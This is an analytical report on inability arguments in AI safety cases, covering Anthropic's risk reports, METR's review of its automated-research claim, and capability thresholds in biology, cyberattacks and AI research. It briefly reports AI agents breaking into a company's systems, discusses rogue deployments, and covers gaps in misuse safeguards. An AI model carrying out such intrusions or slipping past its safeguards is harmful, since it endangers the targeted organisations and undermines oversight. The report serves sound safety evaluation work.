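time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level)

Suppose a model can complete hacking tasks that take a professional one hour, and would become dangerous at eight hours, which is three doublings away. If better tools double the task length every six months, the inability argument will hold for 18 months. If the doubling takes three months, it will hold for nine. If the evaluators missed half of the model's ability, and it can already complete two-hour tasks, only two doublings remain.

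The developer must reserve some of this time to react. If testing takes one month and withdrawing the model takes two, the final round of tests must begin at least three months before the model is expected to become dangerous.

Anthropic said in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that it expected to issue such reports every three to six months. The August report described the situation on 15 July, so it was already a month out of date when published. If the next report took six months, readers would by then be relying on seven-month-old information, except where Anthropic had updated it in the documents it publishes with each new model.

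Forecasts can reduce the need for constant retesting. Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating from how a model's abilities relate to the computing power used to train it. This is more helpful for predicting the next model than what people will do with the current one. For example, a trend line based on training compute would probably not have predicted chain-of-thought prompting.

If a retest or forecast goes badly, a developer that controls every copy of the model can withdraw it. This is impossible once the weights are published, so the original case has to cover everything anyone might do to the model for as long as copies exist. A company that keeps its weights private can end up in the same position. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) warns that criminals could steal a model's weights and publish them.

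### Inability in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have written safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model reaches them. Under these frameworks, a model below the threshold for a capability needs only ordinary safeguards. A finding that a model is below the threshold therefore serves as an inability argument, even if nobody calls it a safety case.

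In 2023, Anthropic committed to securing a model's weights in specified ways if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. As Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, a system is probably safe if either it cannot replicate by itself, or its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well enough. The developer does not have to show anything about security or monitoring as long as it can show that the system cannot replicate.

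Anthropic's February report shows how much can depend on such a finding. Models with weaker capabilities in chemical and biological weapons got basic protections called ASL-2, including training to refuse harmful requests and a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Stronger models got ASL-3, which added real-time screening of conversations for dangerous content, checks on users who want an exemption from the screening, payments to people who find ways round it, and better protection against theft. Claude Haiku 4.5, a major commercial product, was under ASL-2, so Anthropic was still relying largely on its inability to help with such weapons.

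Companies write the thresholds they have to meet, and they can rewrite them. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Mowshowitz examines a change to Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to be whether a model could "significantly help threat actors". It is now whether a model could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning that of world-leading specialists. A model that saved a weapons team years of work but couldn't replace its best scientist could cross the old threshold and stay below the new one.

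Anthropic called this a revision in its policy and a clarification in the document published with the model. Mowshowitz considers it a weakening. He later accepted that replacing rare expertise was a reasonable main danger to look for, but he still worried about looking for nothing else. A narrower threshold may be easier to test, but finding that a model is below it rules out fewer dangers.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

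Suppose tests leave a developer 70 per cent confident that a model is below the dangerous level. If its rule is to add safeguards only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, it will add none. It will add them if its rule is to do so unless it can show that the model is not dangerous, because 70 per cent confidence is much too low to show that. Like a safety case, the second rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe.

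Anthropic applied the second rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said that it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, although it could still do so for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. One of its trials helps to explain the difference. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte marked the results. People who had only the internet scored 25 per cent. Those who also had a version of Claude without safeguards did better:

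| Model | Average score | Uncertainty | Top of the range | Score at Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 42% | ± 11 points | 53% | 70% |
| Opus 4 | 63% | ± 13 points | 76% | 70% |

The threshold was an uplift of 2.8 times, which in this trial meant a score of 70 per cent. The averages for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below it, but the range of uncertainty for Opus 4 extended above it. The trial was therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but it was inconclusive for Opus 4.

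The trial did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous either. Every participant who used it made critical mistakes. A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability can no longer make an inability argument about that capability, but its model may still be harmless.

### Biology

Within about three months in 2025, four leading companies stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. AI Lab Watch lists the four models, starting with Anthropic's Opus 4 in May. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which it rated "High" in biology as a precaution. In August, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have such capabilities, and xAI said the same of Grok 4, which it had released in July. All four companies said their models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons.

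The inability argument may have been weak for some time before the companies gave it up that summer. AI Lab Watch argues that they had never properly shown that the previous generation of models lacked these capabilities. Advanced models were already beating almost all expert virologists on questions about their own specialities.

Anthropic has given up the inability argument for known weapons but still makes it for new ones. Its CB-1 threshold covers help for individuals or small groups who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore has to argue both that its safeguards prevent help with known weapons and that the model is not capable enough to give the necessary help with new ones.

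There is a plausible objection to the second argument. In its August report, Anthropic said that its models' poor strategic judgement made it unlikely that anyone could get much help from a single conversation. Mowshowitz argues that an attacker may not need help with strategy. A well-funded team could have a good plan but be stuck on one technical problem, which a model with poor judgement might still solve.

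Anthropic also argues that such an attack would need several unlikely events in a row. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given group attempts to make such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500:

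0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002

The two results differ by a factor of 400, so the calculation offers only loose reassurance. Mowshowitz also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. A low estimate of that chance is therefore not a separate reason for reassurance if it already assumes that the model helps little.

### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the inability argument has failed more completely. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, again as a precaution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities, the next level up. In September, about seven months after the first "High" rating, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached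 that level.

Outside tests, which don't rely on a company rating its own product, showed the same trend. As described earlier, versions of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, one on a company network and the other on industrial systems.

A developer could reply that the simulated company network had no active defenders. That reply was reasonable in the spring, but it became much harder to make after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Companies gave up the inability argument in biology because they could no longer prove it, whereas in cybersecurity people have watched models do what they were supposed to be incapable of doing.

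Developers of the strongest models can no longer credibly make a general claim that their models are too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer of a small model could still make that claim, because such a model may be unable to break into anything important.

### Automated AI research

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, progress might be fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries or to produce systems that nobody could control. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low because the model was not close to being able to fully automate that work. Anthropic relied on this limit alone, without a separate argument about how the model behaved or how people used it.

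Some of Anthropic's own tests no longer supported the claim. On one set of research tasks, the company had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The designer of the tests had set the threshold by judgement, so this score does not prove that the model could match an entry-level researcher, but it does not rule that out. When a similar doubt arose in biology, Anthropic had added safeguards. This time it looked for other evidence and relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees described earlier.

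#### METR's review

In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined this argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

METR's most damaging objection is to the survey's answer options. When asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, employees could choose nothing lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero, so the survey could not have distinguished a very low risk from a substantial one even if all 16 had chosen that answer. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

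METR also doubted that people can judge these things accurately, because in its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers about how AI affected people's work. The survey may have made this worse through its wording. It told employees that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and it introduced the main question by asking about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

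METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five of the employees and had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them. But one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, so METR objected to Anthropic counting that missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

The other objections would apply even to a perfect survey. An AI system could run experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. That would not be full automation, but METR thought it could speed up progress enough to cause the same harm. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming models would automate it before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it and, ideally, to compare how automation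 was progressing in each field.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's published argument did not hold up, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The survey covered only the next three months, but Anthropic allowed itself up to six months between reports. Even an accurate forecast could have expired before the company replaced it.

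#### Anthropic's position in August

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", and was less sure of its rating. The report covered an unreleased model, called Model 2, that Anthropic used heavily for its own work. Axios quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Anthropic now argued that its models could not substitute for its whole research staff. Part of the evidence was CoBench, a new test in which a model has to find the underlying causes of problems that had come up inside the company and that its staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 50.3 per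 cent and Model 2 62.8 per cent.

That leaves a gap of about 22 points, which is more informative than a survey answer of "below 50 per cent". But the gap is only as meaningful as the 85 per cent estimate, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. On an index of general ability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of normal progress. A forecast based on that index would suggest that the inability argument would last longer than a forecast based on CoBench would.

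Anthropic's framework also sets a threshold for partial automation, which METR had said the February argument overlooked. A model crosses it if AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to contribute. Anthropic believes AI is already speeding up its research, but by less than that. This is hard to check because it requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI.

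### Did inability arguments fail within a year?

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted "inability arguments will fail over the next year". At the time, models were quickly reaching top scores on the tests that companies used to show what the models could not do. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 per cent that human experts achieved with internet access.

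For biology, Shlegeris's prediction came true months before its deadline, at least for known weapons and the strongest models. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's first "High" rating came about a year after the prediction, and the clearest evidence came a few months after that. For AI research, his prediction was too early, since Anthropic was still making an inability argument in August 2026, about a year and a half after he made it, although with less confidence and weaker tests.

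Companies also still make inability arguments about their smaller models and about new kinds of biological weapon. METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust was partly an inability argument, though it assumed that the company would investigate.

The prediction was largely correct for misuse if "fail" means that developers can no longer show that their best models lack a dangerous capability. If "fail" means that the models definitely have the capability, the evidence is strong for cyberattacks but much less clear for biological weapons.

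### What developers argue instead

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies would next argue that their models cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard", rather than that the models cannot do them at all. For misuse, this argument requires a company to stop people both from getting dangerous help through its own service and from stealing the weights and running the model without safeguards.

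AI Lab Watch judged in 2025 that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI said its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but it did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve gas. AI Lab Watch found the companies' claims about theft either inadequate or doubtful.

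Developers can also offer the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so the case for releasing it to everyone cannot rest on inability. Anthropic wrote that breaking the previous pair's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

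Safeguards can also fail because somebody forgets to apply them. For almost a year, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's biological screening did not cover some conversations with contractors giving feedback on its models, because the system had labelled those conversations as internal use. The gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. This mistake would not have affected an inability argument, which does not depend on screening.

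Another approach is to compare a new model with one already in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison avoids repeating that whole assessment, but any mistake in it carries over to Opus 5. A model that is no more capable overall may still be better at a specific task an attacker needs it for.
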